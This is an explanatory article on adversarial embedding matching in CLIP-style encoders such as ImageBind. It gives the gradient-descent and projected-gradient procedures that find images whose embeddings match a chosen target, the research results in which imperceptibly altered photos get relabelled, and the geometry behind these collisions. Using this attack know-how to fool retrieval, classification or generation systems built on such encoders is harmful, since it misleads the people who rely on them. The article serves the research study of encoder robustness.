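# Finding images that match a target embedding in CLIP-style models, and how this differs from attacking a classifier

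## What are a shared image-text embedding and a match within it?

A CLIP-style model is a pair of neural networks, called encoders, that turn images and texts into vectors, called embeddings, in one shared space. Training places a photograph's embedding closer to the embedding of its own caption than to those of other captions. The name comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Software for image search, classification and generation builds on these encoders, and much of it works from the embedding alone. Such software must treat two images with the same embedding alike, however different they look. Gradient descent on the pixels can find images whose embeddings lie close to that of a chosen target image, and some of these images look nothing like the target.

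### Two encoders, trained on captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original CLIP model on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. They built two versions of the image encoder, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and mixes information between the patch vectors over many layers. It then pools the result into a single vector, and a final matrix multiplication projects that vector into the shared space. The text encoder, also a transformer, does much the same with the word pieces of a caption. "Embedding" normally means the vector after pooling and projection.

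Training is contrastive, which means that it compares right pairs with wrong ones. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Guided Decoding*, give the formulas in compact form. For an image embedding $f$ and a text embedding $g$, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{sim}(f,g) = s\,\frac{f\cdot g}{\|f\|\,\|g\|}$$

where $s$ is a scaling factor. In a batch of $B$ pairs, the model's probability that image $i$ belongs with caption $i$ is

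$$P(T_i\mid I_i)=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f_i,g_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f_i,g_j))}$$

The same formula with the image and caption swapped gives the probability of the image given the caption, and training adjusts both encoders to raise the logarithms of both probabilities. A batch of four pairs yields sixteen similarities, of which the four for true pairs should rise and the other twelve should fall.

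This objective is relative. It requires each caption to match its image better than the other captions in the batch do, and it has no term that makes an embedding preserve image details this comparison doesn't need. It also doesn't directly constrain how the model embeds pixel patterns that never occur in the training images.

The fraction in the similarity formula is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In practice, the software first divides each embedding by its length, so every embedding has length 1 and the cosine is the dot product. For unit vectors $u$ and $v$ at angle $\theta$, the squared distance $\|u-v\|^2$ equals $2-2\cos\theta$, so the angle determines the distance. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees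 and a distance of about 0.14.

### Zero-shot classification

In zero-shot classification, a trained model labels images from categories that nobody trained it to recognise. The user writes each candidate label into a template such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding. The model then picks the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the text embeddings as static classification weights. Changing the list of labels therefore gives a new classifier without further training.

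The sample code in OpenAI's usage instructions for CLIP, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, compares an image of a diagram with the labels "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and outputs 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. To turn cosines into percentages, the software multiplies each cosine by the scaling factor, exponentiates, and divides by the sum. Radford and colleagues capped that factor at 100, and the sample code of OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation, also multiplies by 100. With that factor, the percentages imply that the cosine for "a diagram" was only about 0.055 higher than the cosine for "a dog". The cosines in this table are made up for illustration, but the gaps between them are right, so they reproduce the percentages.

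| Label | Cosine similarity | Multiplied by 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a diagram | 0.255 | 25.5 | 99.3% |
| a dog | 0.200 | 20.0 | 0.4% |
| a cat | 0.197 | 19.7 | 0.3% |

Adding the same amount to all three cosines would leave the percentages unchanged. A probability of 99% therefore means that the image is closer to one label than to the others on the list, but it indicates little about how close the image is to any of them. Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space (the modality gap), so a correct label can rank first with a cosine far below 1.

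### The encoders in use, and their sizes

OpenAI's models from 2021 are still heavily used. An April 2026 copy of the model list on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, shows 28.8 million downloads for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer with patches of 14 by 14 pixels. It shows 398,000 for a ViT-H/14 model trained on data from the group LAION.

Newer model families keep the two encoders but change the training. MetaCLIP replaced raw web data with a filtered training set, according to *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026). *Meta CLIP 2* trained on image-text pairs from around the world instead of only English ones. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that SigLIP uses a pairwise sigmoid loss, which classifies each image-text combination as a match or not, independently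 of the others in the batch, and that SigLIP 2 adds training objectives that improve the features of individual image patches. The *open clip torch* package page lists zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, of 85.4% for the largest Perception Encoder model and 85.0% for the largest SigLIP 2 model.

In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) connected 70 encoder configurations to each of three small language models and scored the combinations on eleven benchmarks. The 70 configurations give a fair picture of what researchers now choose from. Of these, 43 belonged to OpenAI CLIP, MetaCLIP, MetaCLIP 2, SigLIP 2 or Perception Encoder, and SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP models consistently ranked highest.

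*ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) extends the shared space to audio, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. Each new type of data gets its own encoder, trained against the embeddings of paired images. The image and text encoders come from an OpenCLIP ViT-H model and stayed frozen during that training.

Matching depends on the sizes of the image and the embedding. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. The embedding has 512 numbers in the smaller vision transformers that OpenAI released, 768 in ViT-L/14, and 1,024 in ImageBind. The image therefore has 294 times as many numbers as the embedding in the smaller OpenAI models and 147 times as many in ImageBind.

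### Encoder and head

*Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) divides systems built on such a model into a large foundation stage, which many applications share, and a small application-specific stage. The first stage is the encoder $f$, and the second is the head $h$, which receives only the embedding and not the image itself, so the output for an image $x$ is $h(f(x))$. If two images have exactly the same embedding, every possible head gives the same output for both. If the embeddings are only close, the outputs will usually be close too, but a head with a decision boundary between the two embeddings can still separate them.

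A zero-shot classifier is one such head, with the text embeddings as its weights. Another common head is a linear classifier trained on the outputs of a frozen encoder. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) compares such classifiers on CLIP, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP encoders, among others, for telling a live face from a fake one held up to a camera. Retrieval systems store the embeddings of an image collection and return the images whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the query's embedding.

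An image generator can also be a head. Girdhar and colleagues took a pretrained DALL-E 2 decoder, built to accept CLIP text embeddings, and gave it ImageBind's audio embeddings instead, and it produced images from sounds. The decoder had no way to check where a vector came from, so it would also accept one that someone obtained by manipulating pixels. Stable Diffusion and similar generators are usually guided by CLIP's text encoder, as Kim and colleagues note, so matching an image embedding does not affect them in ordinary use.

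Language models that accept images are a partial exception to the scheme. In systems like those that Yang and colleagues tested, the language model receives the separate patch vectors through a small connecting network. Many different sets of patch vectors can pool to the same vector, so a match in the pooled embedding does not guarantee that the language model gets the same input. Any claim that a match fools "every downstream model" should be read as covering only the models that use the matched embedding.

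### What counts as a match

The target embedding is the vector to be matched, computed from a chosen image or text. A match is an image whose embedding lies within a stated distance or angle of the target embedding. The matching set is the set of all images that match a given target to a stated tolerance; for a unit-length target $t$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ it is

$$M_\varepsilon(t)=\{x : \cos(f(x),t)\ge 1-\varepsilon\}$$

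A collision is stricter than a match because it requires two different inputs to give exactly the same output. A classifier-specific attack is a small image change optimised to alter one classifier's output, and it need not bring the image's embedding near any chosen vector.

A claim that an image matches a target has to include the tolerance, because images that merely resemble each other already have fairly high cosine similarity. Kim and colleagues recovered text prompts from photographs, generated new images from those prompts, and used a separate CLIP model to measure the embedding similarity between each photograph and its new version. With prompts of 32 word pieces, the similarity averaged 0.67 on photographs from MS COCO and 0.49 on a sample of web images from LAION-400M. A match at 0.95 or 0.99 is much closer than these averages, even though the new images were generated to share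 the originals' content. Typical values differ between encoders.

In these models, two images can have nearly the same embedding even though they look different. Images that look the same can also have very different embeddings.

Mild forms of both occur without anyone searching for them. Radford and colleagues found this when they tried to use CLIP's embeddings to detect duplicate images in their data. Different objects that people would describe in the same words, such as two footballs, had almost perfect similarity. Copies of one picture resized by different methods could have surprisingly low similarity, particularly if the picture contained fine textures like fur or stripes. Training on captions pushes images with the same description together, so the similarity of the footballs is not very surprising. The low similarity of the resized copies is harder to explain, because no caption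 would distinguish them.

Salman and colleagues deliberately produced much stronger cases. In their main experiments, on ImageBind, they used a gradient-based search to change an image until its embedding approached that of another image. The changes were so small that the paper multiplies them by 50 to make them visible. Pictures of cats acquired the embeddings of other images while looking unaltered, and the unmodified ImageBind model classified them as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. The researchers also gave pictures of a church, some golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and a strawberry very similar embeddings, and the model labelled every one of them as a boy with a tench, a kind of fish.

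Both results come from the same altered photograph of a church. It still looks like the original, but their embeddings are far apart. It looks nothing like the photograph of the boy holding a fish, but their embeddings are close. The experiments show that an image with the boy photograph's embedding exists very near the church photograph in pixel space, though they do not show that an ordinary, unedited photograph of a church has that embedding. Salman and colleagues report the same outcome for every image they tried. They also reached chosen embeddings from randomly generated images, so the search does not have to start from a photograph.

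## How does gradient descent find an image that matches a target embedding?

Salman and colleagues made the altered church photograph with gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. Training changes a network's weights in many small steps to reduce an error. *Unaligning Everything* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024), a later paper on the same procedure, explains that this search keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead. Running the search requires a copy of the encoder with its weights, because every step uses derivatives through all of the encoder's layers.

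### The procedure

The error to reduce, called the loss, is half the squared distance between two embeddings:

$$L(x)=\tfrac12\,\|f(x)-t\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding of the current image $x$, and $t$ is the target embedding. The loss is zero only when the two are equal. With pixel values that run from 0 to 1, a search goes like this:

1. Choose a start image $x_0$ and a target image. Run the target image through the encoder once and keep its embedding $t$.
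2. Run the current image through the encoder and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate, which means working backwards through the encoder's layers to find how the loss changes with each pixel. The list of these derivatives is the gradient.
4. Subtract a small multiple of the gradient from the pixels. The multiple is the step size, or learning rate.
5. Clip the result: set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so that the result is still a valid image.
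6. Stop if the embedding lies within the stated tolerance of the target. Otherwise go back to the second step.

After the first step, the search uses only the target image's embedding. The loss does not include the target's pixels, so an image does not get a lower loss just for looking like the target.

The tolerance is easiest to set when both embeddings have length 1. The loss then equals one minus the cosine similarity, so a search for an image with a similarity of 0.99 can stop once the loss falls to 0.01. Alternatively, the search can run for a fixed number of steps, after which we measure how close the image's embedding is to the target.

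### Where the gradient comes from

Write $d=f(x)-t$ for the difference between the embeddings. The loss is half the sum of the squares of its coordinates, $\tfrac12\sum_i d_i^2$. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to pixel value $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}=\sum_i d_i\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}$$

The derivatives $\partial f_i/\partial x_j$ form the Jacobian $J$, a matrix with one row for each embedding coordinate and one column for each pixel value. For all pixels together, the formula becomes

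$$\nabla L=J^{\top}\big(f(x)-t\big)$$

A pixel therefore changes a lot if it strongly affects coordinates that are still far from their targets, and doesn't change if it affects no coordinates.

ImageBind's Jacobian has about 154 million entries, but the software doesn't need to build it. Backpropagation starts from $d$ at the output and computes $J^{\top}d$ directly. Salman and colleagues write the gradient formula with an approximation sign because they evaluate the Jacobian at the start image. Backpropagation at each new image gives the gradient there without that approximation.

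### A toy encoder with three pixels

Take an encoder that turns an image of three pixels into the two numbers $(x_1,\,2x_2)$. Its Jacobian is the same everywhere:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The start image is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and its embedding is (0.5, 1.0). With the target embedding (0.6, 0.8), the difference $d$ is (−0.1, 0.2) and the loss is 0.025. Multiplying $d$ by the transposed Jacobian gives the gradient (−0.1, 0.4, 0). A step of size 0.2 moves the image to (0.52, 0.42, 0.5), and the loss drops to 0.004. Further steps give these values:

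| Steps taken | Image | Embedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.500, 0.500, 0.5) | (0.500, 1.000) | 0.02500 |
| 1 | (0.520, 0.420, 0.5) | (0.520, 0.840) | 0.00400 |
| 2 | (0.536, 0.404, 0.5) | (0.536, 0.808) | 0.00208 |
| 3 | (0.549, 0.401, 0.5) | (0.549, 0.802) | 0.00131 |
| 10 | (0.589, 0.400, 0.5) | (0.589, 0.800) | 0.00006 |

The second coordinate gets close to its target within two or three steps, while the first takes much longer. Each step multiplies the first coordinate's error by 0.8 and the second's by 0.2. The factor is $1-\eta s^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $s$ is the coordinate's sensitivity to its pixel, which is 1 for the first coordinate and 2 for the second. The sensitivity is squared because it enters once in the gradient and again when the changed pixel passes through the encoder.

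This factor also limits the step size. With a step size of 0.5, the second coordinate's error flips its sign at every step without shrinking, and at 0.6 it grows by 40% each time. The step size must therefore be small enough for the most sensitive direction, and the search takes as long as the error in the least sensitive direction takes to shrink.

The third pixel keeps its starting value. If it had started at 0.9, the search would have ended at (0.6, 0.4, 0.9), a different image with the same embedding.

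The end point (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) is also the exact match closest to the start image. This holds for every linear encoder as long as the search converges and clipping doesn't interfere. Each step is a combination of the Jacobian's rows, so the search leaves out any change that wouldn't affect the embedding. This helps explain why a search with no limit on pixel changes can still end with an image that looks unchanged.

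A real encoder is only approximately linear, and only over limited distances. When Salman and colleagues gradually blended one original image into its altered version, the embedding changed roughly linearly. They note that quadratic or linear programming could find the smallest possible change, depending on how one measures size. They used plain gradient descent because it worked in every case they tried. This fits their Jacobian measurements, in which the embedding changes about a hundred times faster along the search's direction than along a random one.

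### Squared distance or cosine

Squared distance depends on the lengths of the two embeddings as well as on the angle between them. For embeddings $u$ and $v$ with lengths $a$ and $b$ at angle $\theta$,

$$\tfrac12\|u-v\|^2=\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)-ab\cos\theta$$

If the software scales every embedding to a fixed length, $a$ and $b$ are constants, and reducing the squared distance is the same as reducing the cosine loss, $1-\cos\theta$.

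The choice between cosine loss and squared-distance loss matters when embedding lengths can vary. In the toy encoder, an image that begins with the pixels 0.3 and 0.2 has the embedding (0.3, 0.4), which points in the same direction as the target (0.6, 0.8) but is half as long. The cosine loss is zero, while the squared-distance loss is 0.125, five times its value at the start of the example.

The gradients differ too. For a target of length 1, with $z=f(x)$, $\hat z=z/\|z\|$ and cosine similarity $c$, the gradient of the cosine loss is

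$$\nabla(1-c)=-\frac{1}{\|z\|}\,J^{\top}(t-c\,\hat z)$$

The vector in brackets is the part of the target perpendicular to the current embedding, so the search favors pixel changes that turn the embedding, regardless of their effect on its length. At the toy start image this gives about (−0.14, 0.14, 0), which changes the first two pixels by equal amounts. The squared-distance gradient (−0.1, 0.4, 0) changes the second pixel four times as much as the first, partly because it also shortens the embedding.

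Salman and colleagues minimise the squared distance to the target embedding and plot the cosine similarity separately. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, minimise one minus the cosine similarity. They work with ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which adds sound to CLIP's images and text, and explain that encoders for different kinds of data can normalise their outputs differently. Cosine suits downstream software that ranks embeddings by cosine similarity. If a head reads embeddings without normalising them, the embedding's length also has to match the target's.

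### The start image and a limit on pixel changes

When the changes are small, the result looks much like the starting image. A search that starts from a photograph of a church can therefore produce a picture of a church with another picture's embedding. A search that starts from random pixels needs an image prior to produce a recognisable image.

The basic loss does not keep the image close to its starting point. A researcher can run the search without a limit and measure the change afterwards, or set a limit $\varepsilon$ on how much any pixel may change. Earlier work on image classifiers also used such a limit. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a method by Sabour and colleagues that minimises the squared distance between a network's internal representations of two images, subject to a maximum change per pixel. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*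 (2019) points out that the method needs a target image and a chosen layer but no target label. Sabour and colleagues also converted the altered images' representations back into pictures, which resembled the target images.

The usual algorithm for a limited search is projected gradient descent. It adds one operation to each step: the software resets any pixel that has moved too far to the nearest permitted value. With the clipping to valid values included, the update is

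$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{[x_0-\varepsilon,\;x_0+\varepsilon]}\big(x_k-\eta\,\nabla L(x_k)\big)\Big)$$

Some versions of gradient descent use only the sign of each derivative. *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors* (2019) describes a version for attacking a classifier where every pixel with a nonzero derivative moves by the same amount before clipping. In the toy example, a sign step would raise the first pixel and lower the second by the same amount, although the second pixel's derivative is four times as large in magnitude.

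A limit on how far each pixel can move can make the target unreachable. In the toy example, both active pixels have to move by 0.1. With a limit of 0.05, the search ends at (0.55, 0.45, 0.5) with a loss of 0.00625, and more steps don't reduce the loss.

Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off on real encoders. They paired 100 ImageNet photographs with the embeddings of random text labels and ran 7,500 steps of projected gradient descent at each of five limits. The table gives the average cosine similarity to the target, which may differ for image targets. The limits are in units of 1/255, the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

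| Largest change per pixel | ImageBind | AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| none (original image) | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1 level | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 4 levels | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 8 levels | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 16 levels | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 32 levels | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Most of the gain comes from the first four levels. Doubling the limit from 16 to 32 adds only 0.01 for ImageBind and 0.02 for AudioCLIP. Even with a limit of 32 levels, the average match in AudioCLIP is looser than the average match in ImageBind with a limit of 4. A report of a match therefore needs to include the pixel limit as well as the tolerance.

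### The image-to-image study of January 2024

*Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (January 2024) introduced Salman and colleagues' procedure for matching one image's embedding to another's. Gradient searches for a chosen embedding already existed. Sabour and colleagues had matched the hidden layers of classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues had posted their ImageBind attack in August 2023. Salman and colleagues instead used the search to find out which images an encoder treats as equivalent, and they used a classifier only to check the results.

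Their main encoder was ImageBind's image encoder, which has 630 million parameters. They took images from ImageNet, MS-COCO and Google's Open Images. The search worked with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.09. It converged after around 25,000 iterations at the lowest rate and around 3,000 at the highest.

The paper attributes this tolerance to the encoder being nearly linear over the region the search crosses. The iteration counts only partly fit that explanation. In a linear encoder with suitably small steps, raising the learning rate 90-fold would cut the iterations about 90-fold, to roughly 280, but they fell only about eightfold. Overshooting along the most sensitive directions or curvature in the encoder could explain the difference, but the study doesn't separate the two.

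The researchers repeated the search on three of OpenAI's CLIP vision transformers, ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. They also tried BEiT, DeiT, Swin, ViTMAE and ViTMSN, which are vision transformers without a paired text encoder. The search also succeeded in the examples they show from these models, so it doesn't depend on training with captions. The paper shows only one example of a search that starts from a random image.

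The study doesn't report how many image pairs were tested, and it gives no success rate except to say that the method worked on all the images the researchers used. It doesn't define how close a match must be to count as a success, list the final similarities, quantify the pixel changes, or mention clipping. The plots of typical runs and the changed labels are good evidence that the search works on these encoders, but they don't show how close a match to expect on average or how often the search falls short.

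### What followed

A month later, Salman, Shams and colleagues (2024) reported some of the missing numbers in *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models*. They used all 13,394 images of Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes such as parachutes, golf balls and churches. For each image, they ran the search towards nine targets, one from each of the other classes, for a total of 120,546 searches.

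The researchers used a real image's embedding as the target for each class. To choose the image, they averaged the embeddings in the class and found the image whose embedding was closest to that average. They didn't use the average itself because it might be a vector that no image produces, and using a real image's embedding guaranteed that at least one image matched the target exactly.

According to the paper, all the searches succeeded with invisible changes. ImageBind labelled 99.38% of the original images correctly and none of the altered ones. In a run that the paper calls typical, the cosine similarity reached 0.98 and the average pixel difference stayed below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Because this is an average, single pixels may have changed by more, whereas Zhang and colleagues' limits apply to every pixel.

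This is much stronger evidence that the search is reliable, at least for ImageBind and these ten classes, but it is less informative about how close the matches are. The paper reports a cosine of 0.98, an angle of about 11 degrees, for one run, not as an average or minimum over the 120,546 searches. The labels don't show how close the matches are either, because a zero-shot label can change well before the embeddings are nearly equal.

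In the February paper, the researchers also started from web photographs outside Imagenette, showing a stop sign, a road intersection, a bridge, a building and a tunnel, and produced images that the model labelled as a "speed limit 70" sign. In *Unaligning Everything*, first posted in July 2024, Salman and colleagues kept the loss and the update but replaced the target image with a text. An extended version, with Mao Nishino as an additional author, appeared at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in 2025.

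*Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) cites both the January 2024 study and the 2025 paper and classifies the matches in both as approximate. It studies exact collisions, and proves that if two inputs reach a model with any difference, some possible downstream model can tell them apart. Gradient descent brings the embeddings closer together but ordinarily stops before they are identical, so it can't guarantee that the inputs will be indistinguishable to every downstream model.

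They obtain exact collisions earlier, in the software that shrinks a large picture to the encoder's input size. This software computes with whole numbers, and for many resizing settings they could construct a visible change to the large picture that vanishes completely in the small one. As a control, they also computed such changes with fractional values and rounded them to whole pixel values. None of the 72 rounded candidates gave an exact collision, and about 1% of the resized values still differed.

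Rounding also affects matches found by gradient descent, because the search produces fractional pixel values and an ordinary image file stores only 256 levels per colour. Saving the file can shift each value by up to half a level, or about 0.002 on a 0-to-1 scale. A match may well stay within its stated tolerance after such a small shift, but the similarity measured on the saved file is the one that counts.

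## Why do so many different images share nearly the same embedding?

In the toy encoder with three pixels, the third pixel has no effect on the embedding, so the image $(0.6,\,0.4,\,c)$ matches the target for every brightness $c$ from 0 to 1. These matches form a line segment. They exist because the encoder, like ImageBind's, has more inputs than outputs.

### Pixel changes that leave the embedding alone

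For ImageBind, the Jacobian $J$ has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns. A small pixel change $\delta$ moves the embedding by about $J\delta$, and the changes for which $J\delta=0$ make up the null space. A matrix with 1,024 rows has at most 1,024 independent columns, so the null space has at least

$$150{,}528-1{,}024=149{,}504$$

dimensions, which is 99.3% of the total. If the software scales every embedding to length 1, there is one more free direction, because the embedding can no longer change its length.

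Moving along these directions preserves the embedding only to first order. A larger step can change it, and the null space differs from one photograph to another.

Some vision transformers also have free directions that are exact and the same for every image. Their first layer multiplies each patch by a fixed matrix. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which ViT-base turns into 768 numbers. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) computed the null space of this layer in pretrained models and found 2,304 dimensions per patch. Noise along these directions doesn't change the first layer's output, so it can't affect any later layer. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 such patches, which gives 112,896 exact free directions. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has patches and patch vectors of the same sizes, so it has at least as many.

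Smaller patches remove most or all of this effect. Liu and colleagues found only two free dimensions per patch in ViT-base with 16-by-16-pixel patches, and none in ViT-large with the same patch size. In OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the first layer maps each patch's 588 values to 1,024 numbers, so it doesn't have to lose any information. The reduction comes later, when the model pools 256 patches into one vector and projects it to 768 numbers.

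### When free directions join into a continuous set

The null space describes only images very close to a given one. To get from one match to a very different one, you have to follow null-space directions over a long distance, recomputing them along the way.

A second toy encoder shows what can happen. It has two pixels and a single output,

$$e(x)=(x_1-0.5)^2+(x_2-0.5)^2$$

so the images with a given embedding lie on a circle around the mid-grey image (0.5, 0.5). At the image (0.8, 0.9) the embedding is 0.25, and the free direction is the tangent to the circle, (−0.8, 0.6). A step of length 0.1 along it leads to (0.72, 0.96), where the embedding is 0.26. The error comes from curvature, since the circle bends away from its tangent. Ten steps of length 0.01, each along a freshly computed tangent, cover the same distance and end at 0.251.

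Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, and this changes the shape of the matching set:

| Target embedding | Valid images that match it exactly |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | a whole circle |
| 0.36 | four separate arcs, one near each corner of the square |
| 0.50 | the four corner images, such as (0, 1) |
| 0 | the mid-grey image only |

At the mid-grey image the Jacobian is zero, so changing either or both pixels has no first-order effect on the embedding. But no other image has the same embedding, so a large null space doesn't guarantee that other matches exist.

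The missing condition is full rank, which for ImageBind means that the Jacobian's 1,024 rows are independent. If this holds at every image with a given embedding, those images form a smooth surface with 149,504 dimensions, except where the pixel limits cut it off. The null space at each image is then tangent to the surface. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to transformers. It puts two inputs in the same class only if a path joins them along which the output never changes. Inputs with the same output can therefore be in different classes, like the four arcs in the table. The theory assumes full rank, which nobody can check at every possible image.

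Benfenati and colleagues also give an algorithm for following such paths. At each step it picks a random free direction, moves a distance of one divided by the Jacobian's largest singular value (the rate of change in the most sensitive direction), and recomputes the free directions. They ran it on a small four-layer transformer that classifies handwritten digits, where 1,000 steps took about 339 seconds on average. The algorithm changed the patch vectors inside the model instead of the pixels, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about images.

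In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023), Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues followed paths through the pixel space of a full-size image classifier. They started from a photograph of a goose and moved towards one of a Scottish terrier. At each step they removed the part of the change that would, to first order, alter the classifier's confidence, and added a small correction for curvature. The final image looks like the dog, but the classifier labelled every image on the path a goose with very high confidence. Confidence also stayed high along the straight line between the goose photograph and the final image. They report the same outcome for every pairing of five randomly chosen images.

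This result makes long paths plausible for embeddings too, but doesn't prove that they exist, because the path had to keep only one number nearly constant. A path through the images that match an embedding has to do this for 1,024 numbers. Salman and colleagues plot a path along which images stay matched to one embedding, but one example can't show that all matches are connected.

Allowing a tolerance around the target embedding makes the matching images more likely to form one connected set. Because the encoder is continuous, an image inside the tolerance stays inside it after any small enough change, even in a sensitive direction. The matching set is therefore a thick layer around the surface of exact matches, and separate pieces of that surface can merge. In the toy example, allowing any embedding from 0.25 to 0.47 adds the whole circle at 0.25, which connects the four arcs.

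### Collisions must exist

Some images must share exactly the same embedding, whatever the model's architecture or training, because there are far more possible images than possible embeddings. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three 8-bit color values per pixel, has 1,204,224 bits. An embedding of 1,024 numbers with 32 bits each has 32,768. There are therefore $2^{1{,}204{,}224}$ possible images and at most $2^{32{,}768}$ possible embeddings, an average of at least $2^{1{,}171{,}456}$ images per embedding.

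If pixel values can vary continuously, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology gives a more local result. For any image with no pixel value at its limit, and any distance small enough to keep all values valid, some pixel change of exactly that length gives the same embedding whether you add it to the image or subtract it. The theorem needs only a continuous encoder with fewer outputs than inputs, not full rank.

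We can't tell from these arguments what the colliding images look like. Almost all possible 8-bit images look like noise, so every collision could be between two noise images. Colliding images could also be nearly identical copies of one scene. Counting doesn't guarantee that any two existing photographs collide, because just two of the embedding's 1,024 numbers can take enough combinations of values to distinguish 18 quintillion pictures. It also gives only an average number of matches, so a particular target could have few or none. Only experiments can show that images with different meanings have nearly the same embedding.

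### The sensitive directions

The changes in the altered church photograph were too small to see, so the number of free directions can't explain them. The explanation lies in the other directions, and in how much they differ from one another. The singular value decomposition writes the Jacobian as

$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{1024}s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

A small pixel change of length $h$ along $v_i$ moves the embedding by $s_i h$ along $u_i$. The number $s_i$, called a singular value, is the sensitivity in that direction. The three-pixel encoder has singular values 2 and 1. In the linear approximation with full rank, the shortest pixel change that moves the embedding by $d$ has squared length

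$$\|\delta\|^2=\sum_i\left(\frac{u_i\cdot d}{s_i}\right)^2$$

A target is therefore easy to reach if the required movement lies mostly along directions with large singular values.

The high dimension of images also helps. An image has 150,528 pixel values, so changing each by one of its 255 brightness levels gives a pixel change of length $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 \approx 1.52$. Two unit-length embeddings at right angles are only 1.41 apart. If the encoder were linear and every pixel value changed in the right direction, this one-level change could cover that distance with the embedding moving by only 0.93 per unit of pixel change.

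Salman and colleagues computed all 1,024 of the Jacobian's singular values at one image and found that a few directions dominate. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) reports similar results. It measured the Jacobian's effective rank in 26 vision encoders, a number that would be 20 if twenty singular values were equal and the rest were zero. The effective rank was 20.8 for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, 21.7 for ViT-B/32 and 18.7 for ViT-L/14, although these embeddings have 512 or 768 numbers. Chung and Kim estimated only the leading singular values, so the full Jacobians have somewhat higher effective ranks.

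Encoders trained without captions show a similar concentration. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, measured how strongly the output of DINOv2-S, which was trained on images alone, responds to changes in the patch vectors after the first of its twelve blocks. Of the 384 directions in such a vector, 64 accounted for 76.5% of the squared sensitivity. They also applied 120 ordinary distortions, such as noise and compression, to one photograph. Only 9.6% of the resulting squared change fell into those 64 directions, compared with the 16.7% expected for a change with no preferred direction. Clearly visible image damage can therefore have little effect on the output, whereas a gradient search finds directions that affect it a lot.

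In January 2024, Salman and colleagues compared the search with other directions in ImageBind. For a unit-length pixel direction $v$, they estimated the smallest $L$ that satisfies

$$\|f(x_0+\beta v)-f(x_0+\alpha v)\|\le L\,|\beta-\alpha|$$

for all $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in a small range. This is a local Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the embedding changes along that direction. The roughly hundredfold difference between the search's directions and random ones comes from this measurement. Compared with directions in the null space, of which the researchers tested 10,000, the constant was about four orders of magnitude larger along the search's directions. The null-space values were small but not zero, as one would expect from curvature and rounding.

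Moving an image in a random direction changes its embedding slowly, partly because nearly all of that direction lies in the null space. If all 1,024 singular values were equal, the fastest direction would change the embedding only about 12 times as fast as a typical random one, since $\sqrt{150{,}528/1{,}024}$ is 12.1. The factor would be 100 if the embedding were equally sensitive to about 15 directions and insensitive to all others. This estimate is rough because the paper gives the factor only as an order of magnitude, but it fits the effective ranks near 20, which come from a different method and different models.

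### Is the matching set made of flat pieces?

Salman and colleagues describe the set of images that share an embedding as piecewise linear, meaning it consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. They base this on the ReLU, a function in many networks that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network made only of matrix multiplications and ReLUs is exactly linear as long as the same ReLU inputs stay positive.

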